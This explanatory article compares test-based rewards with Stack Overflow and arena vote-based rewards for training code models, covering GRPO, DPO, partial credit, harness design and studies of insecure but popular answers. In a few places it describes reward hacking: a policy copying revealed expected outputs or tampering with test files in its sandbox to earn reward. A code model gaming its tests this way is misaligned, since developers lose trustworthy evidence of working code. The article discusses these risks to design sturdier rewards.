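# Test results and community votes as reward signals for code models

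## What are the two kinds of reward, and what does training do with them?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, many containing code. After that stage, it writes programs much like the ones people publish, including the mistakes. Developers therefore train it further using a signal of which programs are good. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a coding assistant has to know common programming mistakes to correct them, but its own code should resemble the rarer good code it has seen. Developers can get the signal by running a program and checking whether it works, or by asking people which answers they prefer. Either way, they must turn the signal into a number, called the reward, and training makes answers with a high reward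 more likely.

### Tests, votes and other human judgments

A program can fail in several ways. In languages such as C++ or Rust, a compiler translates the source code into machine instructions and stops with an error if the code breaks the language's rules. Python programmers do not see a separate compile step, but an unclosed bracket still stops the program before its first line runs. A valid program may then crash partway through (a runtime error) or finish and return the wrong answer. Programmers catch wrong answers with unit tests, small pieces of code that call a function on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one.

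Execution feedback is the information developers get from compiling or running a program, such as compiler errors, runtime errors, and test results. A test reward is computed from the tests. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise, while graded versions give partial credit. Developers want functional correctness, meaning that the program does what the task asks on every valid input, but tests cover only a sample of those inputs.

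Human preferences come from at least three places. One is Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works: users post questions, other users answer, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Everyone else can vote answers up or down, and an answer's score, or net votes, is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Acceptance therefore records one person's judgment that an answer solved their problem, while net votes combine the opinions of everyone who chose to vote. Stack Overflow tells users that an upvote marks a post as interesting, well-researched and useful, and that a downvote can mean wrong information, poor research or unclear writing. It also recommends upvoting to thank the author. Votes therefore partly reflect correctness, but users don't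 have to run the code before voting.

Arena votes come from people comparing AI models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, introduced the best-known site for this and reported more than 240,000 votes, which agreed well with those of expert raters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models side by side, then picks the better one, declares a tie or rejects both. The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes.

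The third group is paid annotators, who compare answers under an employer's instructions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had contractors compare models of increasing size, and the ratings stopped rising between the two largest. The researchers attributed this to the contractors, who had little training and a reason to finish quickly, rather than concluding that the two models were equally good. Stack Overflow voters, arena visitors and contractors see different answers and have different reasons for judging them, so a result about one group may well not hold for another.

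### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and a test run or some other scorer gives the answer a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this adjustment as the product of two factors, the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more likely and a number for how good the answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In most methods the number is an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than an average answer to the same prompt.

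The update doesn't include an explanation of what was wrong with a bad answer. It can only shift probability among answers that the policy already produces at least occasionally, and some evidence suggests that early gains came mostly from such shifts. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), reinforcement learning on about 144,000 mathematics questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The trained model's most frequent answer was right more often, but the share of questions for which at least one of several attempts was right did not increase. This result comes from one small model and a narrow set of questions, and according to the paper, the choice of questions and the simple method of sampling answers may be partly responsible.

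Most recipes that learn from human preferences also include a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that start out equally likely, with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1 the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely, and the worse answer has effectively vanished.

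Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for using a penalty to hold the policy back. Without it, the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, and it can drift towards kinds of answer on which the reward is no longer accurate. This drift can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert observes that the penalty has become less common as training has moved towards rewards that a program can verify, and that many recipes using such rewards switch it off. A plausible reason is that a program's test result doesn't depend on how far the policy has drifted, whereas a learned score is reliable only near the data it was trained on.

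### Learned scores and three ways to use them

That learned score comes from a reward model, which is trained to score any answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one value. They train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. For example, in *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange sites by drawing two answers to a question and labelling the one with more net votes as better.

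The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a judge prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by four, 98%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the labels, by minimising −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) over all the pairs. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself and does not show that an answer is correct, whereas a test reward of 1 always means that the program passed.

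The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This avoids the instabilities of reinforcement learning but requires generating N answers every time. Where tests exist, they can score the answers instead.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution above to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss that developers can minimise directly on a fixed set of preference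 pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*, is a reinforcement learning method that works with either kind of reward. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

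advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Earlier methods typically trained a second large model to estimate the reward an average answer would receive. The group mean replaces that model. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the exact values depend on the standard deviation convention, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one answer in 64 passes the tests, its advantage is about +7.9, compared with +1 for each passing answer when half the group passes. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, though a lone success on a hard problem may be what the policy should learn from. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes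 nothing to the reward part of the update.

### An invented example

Suppose the task is to remove duplicates from a Python list and keep the remaining items in their original order. The policy writes four answers. You can imagine running the tests, but the vote-style scores are invented and stand in for the output of a reward model trained on community votes.

| Answer | Test reward | Advantage from tests | Vote-style score | Advantage from votes |
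|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` | 1 | +1 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| B: a correct but clumsy loop | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: `list(set(xs))` | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | +0.65 |
| D: code with a syntax error | 0 | −1 | −2.0 | −1.62 |

Both score columns happen to have a mean of 0.5. The population standard deviation is 0.5 for the test rewards and about 1.54 for the vote-style scores.

Answer A works because a Python dictionary keeps its keys in insertion order and holds each key only once. Answer C also removes the duplicates, but it is wrong because a Python set does not preserve order. It could still collect votes because it is short, familiar, and good enough for someone who does not care about order. The vote-style reward makes this wrong answer more likely and gives no push to the correct loop in B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's scores imply a 73% chance that C beats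 B.

The damage depends on the method. With the same scores, best-of-N would return A, which is fine, but it would return C if the policy had not generated A. DPO on a pair that labels C as better than B would directly raise the probability of C relative to B.

Tests, by contrast, reject C but cannot separate A from B, even though most programmers would much rather maintain A. If the group contained only A and B, both test advantages would be zero, while the vote-style scores would give A +1 and B −1. Normalisation gives these values to any two answers with different scores, however small the gap, so it would also magnify a meaningless difference. Qualities beyond correct behaviour, such as readability, idiom, speed and security, are called non-functional. A plain pass-or-fail reward contains no information about them unless somebody writes a test for them.

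Even C fails the tests only if someone chose a suitable input. In the usual implementation of Python, `list(set([1, 2, 2, 3]))` returns `[1, 2, 3]`, which happens to be in the right order, so C would pass a test on that list alone. It fails on `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, where it returns `[1, 2, 3]` instead of `[3, 1, 2]`.

### Where a label comes from and how it reaches the policy

In the example, test results reach the policy through a direct check, and votes reach it through a learned score. This pairing is common, partly because developers can test a new program immediately, but nobody has voted on it yet, so training has to use a model's prediction of the votes. Developers can still choose the source of a label separately from how it reaches the policy.

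Askell and colleagues combined the two kinds of reward differently, using test results to train a preference model. They collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, had their models write new versions, and ran the tests to sort these into correct and incorrect. They then trained the preference model on the resulting pairs. The finished model scored code without running it, and ranked new programs about as well as a model trained to imitate correct code. In some cases, choosing from a larger pool of programs made the top-ranked one less likely to be correct. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* was similarly trained on labels from a rule that checks the final answers to math problems.

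A reward model is execution-free if it scores code without running it, wherever its labels came from. It is vote-derived only if its preference pairs came from community votes. The distinction helps diagnose a bad reward. An execution-free model trained on test labels can score a failing program highly because it mispredicts the test result, which better training might fix. A vote-derived model that prefers C to B may be predicting the votes perfectly, so better training on those votes might not change its preference.

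## How is running a program turned into a reward?

To turn a policy's text output into a numerical reward, developers write a harness, a small program that extracts the code, runs it against the tests and records the results. They have to make a choice at nearly every step, so two reasonable harnesses can give the same program different rewards.

### From an answer to a number

The harness first has to extract the program from the model's answer, since models tend to surround code with explanation. Developers ask for a fixed layout and discard everything else, so a correct program in the wrong layout can fail before it runs. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) told their models to put the program between triple backticks and to use backticks for nothing else. Tasks with several files need more structure. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026)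 had a model return complete replacement files, each labelled with its name. Their strictest setting rejected any answer that touched a file outside an allowed set.

Next, the harness compiles the code or, for Python, checks that it parses. If that works, it runs the program. A very short example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the program and its tests to two files in a temporary directory, starts the testing tool pytest and waits up to three seconds. If pytest reports success, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0, so a missing bracket, a crash, an endless loop and a wrong answer all get the same reward.

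The textbook calls this a teaching skeleton and warns against using it in production. Code from a half-trained model might delete files, fill the memory or contact other machines, so developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach and how long it can run. The time limit makes the reward depend partly on speed, when it would otherwise depend only on correctness. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models that get several tries at a problem, stops each test after 4 seconds. Gehring and colleagues allowed 10 seconds and 1 GB of memory when a problem didn't set its own limits. A correct program that needs six seconds would fail under the 4-second limit but pass under the 10-second one.

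For programming-contest problems, the harness then usually compares the printed text with the expected text, and for a single function it compares return values. Tests nearly always cover only a sample of the possible inputs, but for a few small tasks they can cover all of them. Mishra and colleagues checked a dice-scoring program on all 7,776 ordered rolls of five dice, in each of the game's twelve scoring categories.

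Sandboxes also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the program. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of a sample of early training attempts by a coding agent, a model that issues commands and edits files over many steps. About 16% of the attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. In the worst cases, one fault left the agent with empty output for the next 40 or so steps. Such a fault lowers the reward just as a bad program would, and the developers found that adjusting the training settings could not make up for it.

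Mishra and colleagues flagged infrastructure errors separately and replaced the reward of each affected answer with the average reward of the valid answers in its group. In GRPO, the method from the previous section that compares each answer with its group, this sets the advantage to zero, so the faulty run doesn't push the policy in either direction.

### How much credit should a failing program get?

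An early and influential answer came from Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*. They used four levels:

- −1.0 if the program does not compile
- −0.6 if it compiles but crashes (a runtime error)
- −0.3 if it runs but fails any test
- +1.0 if it passes every test

Le and colleagues chose these values by hand. The largest step, 1.3 points, separates failing a test from passing them all. The −0.3 level gives no partial credit, so a program that passes 19 of 20 tests gets the same reward as one that passes none.

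The two common alternatives are an all-or-nothing reward and the fraction of tests passed. The task of removing duplicates from a list while keeping its order shows how they differ. Answers A and B were correct, C used a set and lost the order, and D had a syntax error. Suppose there are four tests, with inputs `[]`, `[5, 5]`, `[1, 2, 2, 3]` and `[3, 1, 3, 2]`. C passes only the first three. The table gives each reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

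| Answer | All-or-nothing | CodeRL levels | Fraction passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: correct | 1 (+1) | +1 (+0.96) | 1 (+0.76) |
| C: loses the order | 0 (−1) | −0.3 (−0.55) | 0.75 (+0.15) |
| D: syntax error | 0 (−1) | −1 (−1.36) | 0 (−1.68) |

All-or-nothing reward makes C and D equally less likely. The CodeRL levels reduce C's likelihood less than D's. The fractional reward makes C more likely because C scores above the group's average, even though the group contains two correct answers.

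The argument for partial credit is that it lets the policy learn from groups with no correct answer. If the policy had written only C and D, the all-or-nothing reward would give both an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the problem. Either graded reward would give C an advantage of +1 and D an advantage of −1. Whether that helps depends on whether learning to write programs like C brings the policy closer to writing correct ones. C is better than code that does not parse, but turning it into A would take more than fixing a small bug.

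Le and colleagues, whose work predates GRPO, instead took each program's reward and subtracted the reward of the program the model writes when it always picks its most likely next token (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or symbol). They also trained a critic, a smaller model that predicts which of the four outcomes a program will have, and used its predictions to weight individual tokens. One stray space can break a Python program, and without the critic every token in that program would be penalized equally.

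Both additions mattered in the *CodeRL* experiments on APPS, a benchmark with 5,000 training and 5,000 test problems. The 770-million-parameter model initially solved 2.00% of the test problems when given one program per problem. Further training with the full method, mixed with ordinary imitation of correct programs, raised this to 2.20%, or about ten more problems. Without the critic it ended at 1.62%, and without the subtraction at 1.36%, both worse than where it started. These scores are very low by present standards, and *CodeRL* is now mostly of historical interest. Two systems from 2023 then refined the reward scale. PPOCoder used compiler feedback to distinguish kinds of error, and RLTF broke the test result down by how many tests passed, as Ouyang, Qian and colleagues summarise in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026).

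The best direct evidence on partial credit comes from *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of tests passed on three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the other training settings fixed. In the main setting, the fraction gave faster progress at first, but the lead disappeared. With one program per problem, the final scores were 40.9% for the fraction and 40.6% for all-or-nothing. When the model had sixteen tries and needed only one success, all-or-nothing led by 57.6% to 55.6%. On Qwen3-4B, all-or-nothing led even with a single try, by 46.4% to 44.2%. Neither giving harder tests more weight nor switching from the fraction to all-or-nothing a third of the way through training consistently helped.

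The fraction reward carried more information, since 47.2% of programs scored between 0 and 1 in groups where rewards differed at all. To find out why it still did no better, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the policy's sixteen programs was fully correct, and got a correct solution to each from a stronger model. They then made one small update using the fraction reward and measured whether the correct solution had become more likely. On average, its probability barely changed, because different programs in the same group pushed the policy in opposite directions.

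In one example from Li and colleagues, the task is to compute the product of all the numbers in a grid except one, modulo 12345. A crude program that computes one enormous product and divides passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program is much closer to a correct solution but passes fewer tests because of a logical error. A reward based on the fraction of tests passed therefore favours the program with the unworkable approach. Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 sort failed programs into those that small fixes could rescue and those with a different or unsuitable approach. On 57.4% of the problems, at least one program with a bad approach had a positive advantage while a nearly correct one had a negative advantage. This figure is rough because it depends on a language model's labels and on closeness to a single reference solution, and a different algorithm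 isn't always a bad one. The benchmark scores do not depend on those labels.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar result for another kind of partial credit. A 32-billion-parameter model received a higher reward, in steps of one sixth, for programs that could handle larger inputs. The model ended up with the same trade-off between correctness and efficiency as models trained with a pass-or-fail reward.

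Partial credit may still be useful despite both results, because an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal on problems the policy never solves. Developers can also address this by choosing different problems. For one of their training runs, Mishra and colleagues accepted a task only if the starting model solved it in one to three of four initial attempts. A group of attempts is then likely to contain both passes and failures, even though wrong programs get no credit.

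### Why compiling is a weak reward

If the reward depends only on compiling, a policy can earn the maximum without attempting the task, for example by writing a function that ignores its input and returns nothing. The reward also soon stops providing a training signal, because once every program in a group compiles, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero.

Compilation can still earn part of the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing and 0.6 if it also prints anything, and spreads the remaining 0.4 over the tests. This partial credit addresses a real problem, since many of the model's failures were crashes or programs with no output. But a program that prints the same word for every input gets 0.6 before any tests are counted. Le and colleagues saw a milder form of this in 2022. After training, their model produced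 fewer compile errors and passed more tests, but a larger share of its programs crashed.

In May 2026, Ouyang and colleagues tested several such rewards separately. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder are autoregressive, meaning that they write from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many passes. The researchers trained each with GRPO on 1,438 hard problems, using one of five rewards:

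- format: whether the harness can find any code in the answer
- syntax: whether the code parses
- similarity: how closely the code resembles a reference solution in its tokens and structure
- static checking: the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style without running the program
- execution: the fraction of tests passed

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, followed by the percentage on the harder LiveCodeBench.

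| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 88.4 / 29.7 | 84.8 / 33.4 | 65.2 / 13.4 | 70.1 / 17.4 |
| Format | 88.4 / 29.8 | 84.1 / 34.1 | 62.2 / 12.6 | 64.0 / 18.2 |
| Syntax | 89.6 / 29.5 | 84.1 / 33.2 | 49.4 / 10.0 | 66.5 / 16.7 |
| Similarity | 86.6 / 28.0 | 84.1 / 33.6 | 68.9 / 7.1 | 64.0 / 18.8 |
| Static checking | 85.4 / 30.0 | 85.4 / 33.7 | 67.7 / 15.5 | 73.8 / 18.9 |
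| Execution | 91.5 / 29.1 | 84.8 / 33.6 | 59.1 / 12.3 | 68.3 / 19.9 |

The syntax reward did little for the two autoregressive models and made DiffuCoder much worse, lowering its HumanEval score by almost 16 points. Poor results are to be expected because a policy can earn this reward without solving anything, but it is unclear why only DiffuCoder's score fell so much.

Surprisingly, static checking scored higher than execution on HumanEval, by 8.6 points for DiffuCoder and 5.5 for Dream-Coder. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that it outperforms execution on three of the four models and is a more reliable default, but that seems too strong. On Seed-Coder the HumanEval lead is 0.6 points, which is one problem out of 164. Execution scored higher on at least one benchmark for every model, and on Qwen2.5-Coder static checking lowered the HumanEval score below where it was before training. Each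 setting had only one training run. When the researchers trained DiffuCoder on easy problems instead of hard ones, execution scored slightly higher than static checking on LiveCodeBench, 12.3% to 11.5%.

Pylint also doesn't check whether a program does the task, so it would give a tidy program with the wrong algorithm a good score. The gains may arise because weaker models make many shallow mistakes, such as using undefined names, and Pylint catches these on hard problems where few programs pass any test. The diffusion models were also limited to 256 tokens per answer, against 2,048 for the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model type. Still, compared with the simplest checks, static checking added little to the training time of the autoregressive models, while execution roughly doubled it.

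Adding rewards together can work worse than using one alone. DiffuCoder scored 47.6% on HumanEval when trained on the sum of a format reward and an execution reward, lower than with either reward alone. Introducing four rewards in stages, from format to execution, raised the score to 64.6%, close to its starting score.

### Turning test results into preference pairs

Developers can also use test results without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only preference pairs, and a test run can label them. For a passing program and a failing one, the loss is

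−log sigmoid(β × [log-ratio(passing) − log-ratio(failing)])

where each log-ratio compares the program's probability under the policy with that under the starting model, as in the previous section.

In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) built such pairs for models of about 7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 write tests along with a reference solution, and dropped the tests if that solution failed them. This is one way to get tests where none exist. The model being trained then wrote 20 or 50 programs per question, and the researchers removed any that had syntax errors or did not execute. Programs that passed every test became preferred answers and the rest rejected ones. Questions with no passing program were discarded. For DPO, the researchers paired preferred and rejected answers at random. They also tried Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked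 good or bad instead of pairs.

On HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct went from 75.4% to 80.5% with DPO and 81.7% with KTO. Training it only to imitate the passing programs gave 74.4%, so the failing programs were useful here. The gap was smaller for CodeQwen, which started at 83.5% and reached 84.1% with imitation and 86.0% with either preference method. Gains were uneven on harder problems, and KTO was usually more dependable than DPO. A known weakness of DPO may explain this. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can lower the passing program's probability as long as it lowers the failing program's more.

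The choice of rejected programs mattered a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues used only programs that would not run, results were mostly worse than with test-based labels, and sometimes worse than with no training. This is further evidence that whether code runs is a weak signal. They also tried passing programs that they had broken by swapping operators or arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct's average over four benchmarks fell from 71.8% before training to 69.4%. The model's own mistakes worked best, probably because those are the ones it needs to stop making.

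Preference pairs built from test results have the same limits as the tests. Two programs that both pass never form a pair, even if one is much easier to read. A program that passes by luck becomes a preferred answer, and DPO keeps raising its probability relative to the failing program's for as long as the pair stays in the training data.

### Test results as feedback between attempts

Besides a number or a label, a test run produces text, such as an error message or the output a test expected. *RLEF*, by Gehring and colleagues, uses both. The model gets a programming-contest problem and writes a program. The harness runs it on public tests, the examples that come with the problem. If one fails, the harness adds the input, the expected output and the actual output, or the error, to the conversation, and the model tries again. After three attempts, or as soon as the public tests pass, the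 harness runs a separate set of private tests.

The reward is +1 if the final program passes all the public and private tests and −1 if it fails any. An intermediate answer that contains no valid code receives a penalty of 0.2, and a further penalty applies when the model moves away from the starting model. The private tests are important because the feedback reveals the public tests' expected outputs. With public tests alone, the model could copy those outputs into its next program and get the reward.

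Gehring and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, a collection of difficult contest problems. The table shows the share of test problems solved when the model could write at most three programs, either independently or with feedback between them.

| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8B, after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
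| 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.5% |
| 70B, after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback gave the models almost no help, and they often repeated the same program despite a message pointing out the error. After training, feedback raised the larger model's score by about ten points. The previous best result on this test set was 29%, from a system built on GPT-4 that generated 100 programs per problem and submitted five.

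Several checks suggest the models were using the messages and not just guessing again. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with messages from an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer programs. An 8B model trained with the same reward but no feedback reached only 10.9%. Fine-tuning on successful conversations, without reinforcement learning, did not improve test scores. Some of the skill carried over to simpler benchmarks. The 70B model's score rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

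The gain shrank when the model had more tries. With 100 programs and ten submissions per problem, the 70B model improved from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that training had made its answers less varied. This fits the result in *DeepSeekMath*, where reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer correct more often but did not widen the range of problems it could solve at all.

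In November 2026, Mishra and colleagues reported a smaller project that also measures repair. They started from GLM-4.7-Flash and tested on 26 C++ tasks, allowing a second round with test feedback when the first failed. Their best configuration solved 45.2% of the tasks in the first round and 61.5% within two rounds, compared with 1.9% and 17.3% for the starting model.

One of their rewards came from twelve checks on a program that cleans up phone numbers:

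R = (1/12) × Σ (2bₖ − 1), where bₖ is 1 if check k passes and 0 otherwise

The reward is the fraction of checks passed, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. Passing all twelve checks gives +1, passing ten gives +2/3 and passing none gives −1. GRPO's normalisation cancels the rescaling, so Li and colleagues' objections to partial credit apply here too.

The headline improvement overstates the reward's effect. The starting model used the original prompts, while the best configuration received extra information about the required interfaces, which the researchers had derived from the tests. Its score comes from four selected trials, and six of the 26 tasks were also in its training data. A fairer comparison starts from a checkpoint that had learned by imitation and had the same kind of extra information, which solved 36.5% in the first round and 46.2% within two. After further stages of reinforcement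 learning, ending with the phone-number task, the model reached 43.3% and 58.7%. The gain is plausible, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval for the 43.3% score runs from about 29% to 58%. Success on the phone-number task rose from one trial in four to all four, but on another task, Gigasecond, it fell from three to none.

Training improved repair less than it improved first attempts. The best configuration fixed 29.8% of its first-round failures, whereas Luna, a separately hosted reference model, fixed 53.2%. Mishra and colleagues trained on prepared examples of broken code that came with a diagnosis. *RLEF* trained models on their own failed programs, which is closer to what the second round requires.

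### Test rewards in current open models

The 2026 technical reports on open models mostly describe agents working in whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project. A typical task starts from a bug report on GitHub. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits the code, then submits a change. *SWE-World* (2026) explains the two kinds of test that decide whether the change is good. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, so they fail at first and must pass after the change. Pass-to-pass tests cover things that already worked, and they must still pass so that an agent can't fix the bug by breaking something else.

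The reward at the end of an attempt is often all-or-nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model that issued commands in a sandbox without network access and received a reward of 1 only if the test suite passed. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which covers training of Alibaba's Qwen models, also uses a pass-or-fail script as the only reward, for attempts of up to 200 turns. The developers first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the starting model. During training, Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real bug fixes in several programming languages. The developers applied the same method to their flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It scored 75.3% on the related SWE-bench Verified, though that score also reflects the rest of the model's training.

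Some developers still give partial credit. Li and colleagues describe how Xiaomi grouped tests by difficulty for MiMo and gave credit for each part of a problem, and the main signal in *COBALT* is the fraction of tests passed. For agents, much of the recent effort has gone into building more tasks that a harness can check. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes generating executable tasks at scale and learning directly from the results. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 checkable environments built from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Xiaomi trained a later model's coding agent in about 120,000 environments, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

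Tests are also harder to protect from agents. Even a single function can tamper with its tests if the harness runs the two together, as the textbook's pytest example does. An agent with a command line has more opportunities, because it can also find test files in its sandbox and change them while it works. *CodeMidas* (2026) therefore copies the tests into the agent's environment only after the agent has finished, runs them once and returns a reward of 1 or 0.

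## What do Stack Overflow votes record, and how do they become a reward?

Stack Overflow doesn't ask voters for a reason. An upvote on an answer counts the same whether the voter ran the code in a real project, recognised a technique they already trusted, or just found the explanation clear.

Many readers never vote. Users need 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, and they earn points when other people upvote their posts (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019, *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*). A visitor who arrives from a search engine, copies some code and finds that it crashes will usually not affect the vote total. Net votes also hide disagreement, since an answer at zero may have had no votes or ten in each direction.

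### Secure and insecure answers

Much of the research on votes and code quality concerns security. Chen and colleagues searched answers from 2008 to 2017 for Java code that used security libraries. They found 25,855 snippets, kept those with near-copies elsewhere on the site, and labelled 8,690 by hand using fixed rules. They labelled code insecure if, for example, it accepted any server's certificate without checking it or had an encryption key written directly into it. This gave them 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

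The insecure answers had a mean score of 14, against 5 for the secure ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.97 on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the answers' ranks instead of the groups' means). Most likely a few very popular insecure answers pulled up the mean, while a typical insecure answer scored about as well as a typical secure one. Of the five categories, only random number generation showed a significant difference in scores (p = 0.04), and it contained just 2% of the answers.

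Traffic explains some of the gap in mean scores. Threads with insecure answers averaged roughly 36,500 views, and threads with secure answers averaged 18,713. Dividing the mean scores by these figures gives about 0.38 votes per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones, so the ratio of insecure to secure falls from 2.8 to 1.4.

Askers also accepted secure and insecure answers at nearly the same rate (38% and 37%). Answerers' reputation was not much help in identifying secure answers, since 71 of 208 answers from users with at least 20,000 points were insecure.

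Chen and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why some insecure code is popular. A Java programmer whose program can't connect to a server can sometimes remove the error by switching off certificate checks. This fix is short and works immediately, but it also lets an attacker impersonate the server. The proper fix takes more code and some understanding of certificates. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers contained 32 that switched off these checks. Askers had accepted 13 of them, and only one of the 32 included a warning not to use the code in production.

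*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of Android code, found a small difference in the other direction, with secure answers averaging a score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4. It also found that insecure answers with a warning in the comments averaged 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without one. Popular answers probably attract more votes and more critical comments, and a person who spots a flaw can cancel only one upvote. These figures need some caution because the overall insecure average is lower than the averages for insecure answers with and without warnings, which is impossible if all three describe the same set of answers.

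*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeats six security studies on newer data. One of those studies used a detector called DICOS on C, C++ and Android answers. DICOS searches an answer's edit history for signs that someone fixed a security problem, such as changes to risky function calls or new security terms in the surrounding text. In the original study, it flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of other answers as insecure, and the researchers saw no real difference. In the replication, it flagged 7.72% of accepted answers and 6.61% of others, so accepted answers looked slightly worse.

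That reversal should carry almost no weight, because most of the detector's flags were wrong. When Jallow and Bugiel checked 1,788 flagged posts by hand, only 194 (11%) were insecure, whereas the original study reported a precision of 91%. With so many false alarms, a gap of 1.1 percentage points may only mean that something harmless in accepted answers triggers the detector more often. The replication's significance test doesn't resolve this, because it compares the new results with the old ones rather than accepted answers with the rest. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the replication's own total of 30,359 flagged posts out of 1,046,052, or 2.9%.

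Jallow and Bugiel attribute the detector's decline to changes in Stack Overflow's code, which may explain part of it. But when they ran DICOS on the original data, it flagged 26,550 posts, where the original researchers had reported 12,458, so much of the discrepancy existed before they added any new data. By contrast, in another of their replications, which searched Python answers for known insecure patterns, the share of accepted answers with at least one insecure snippet fell from 9.8% to 2.2%.

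Together, these studies give little reason to think that votes or acceptance identify secure code, or that voters systematically prefer insecure code.

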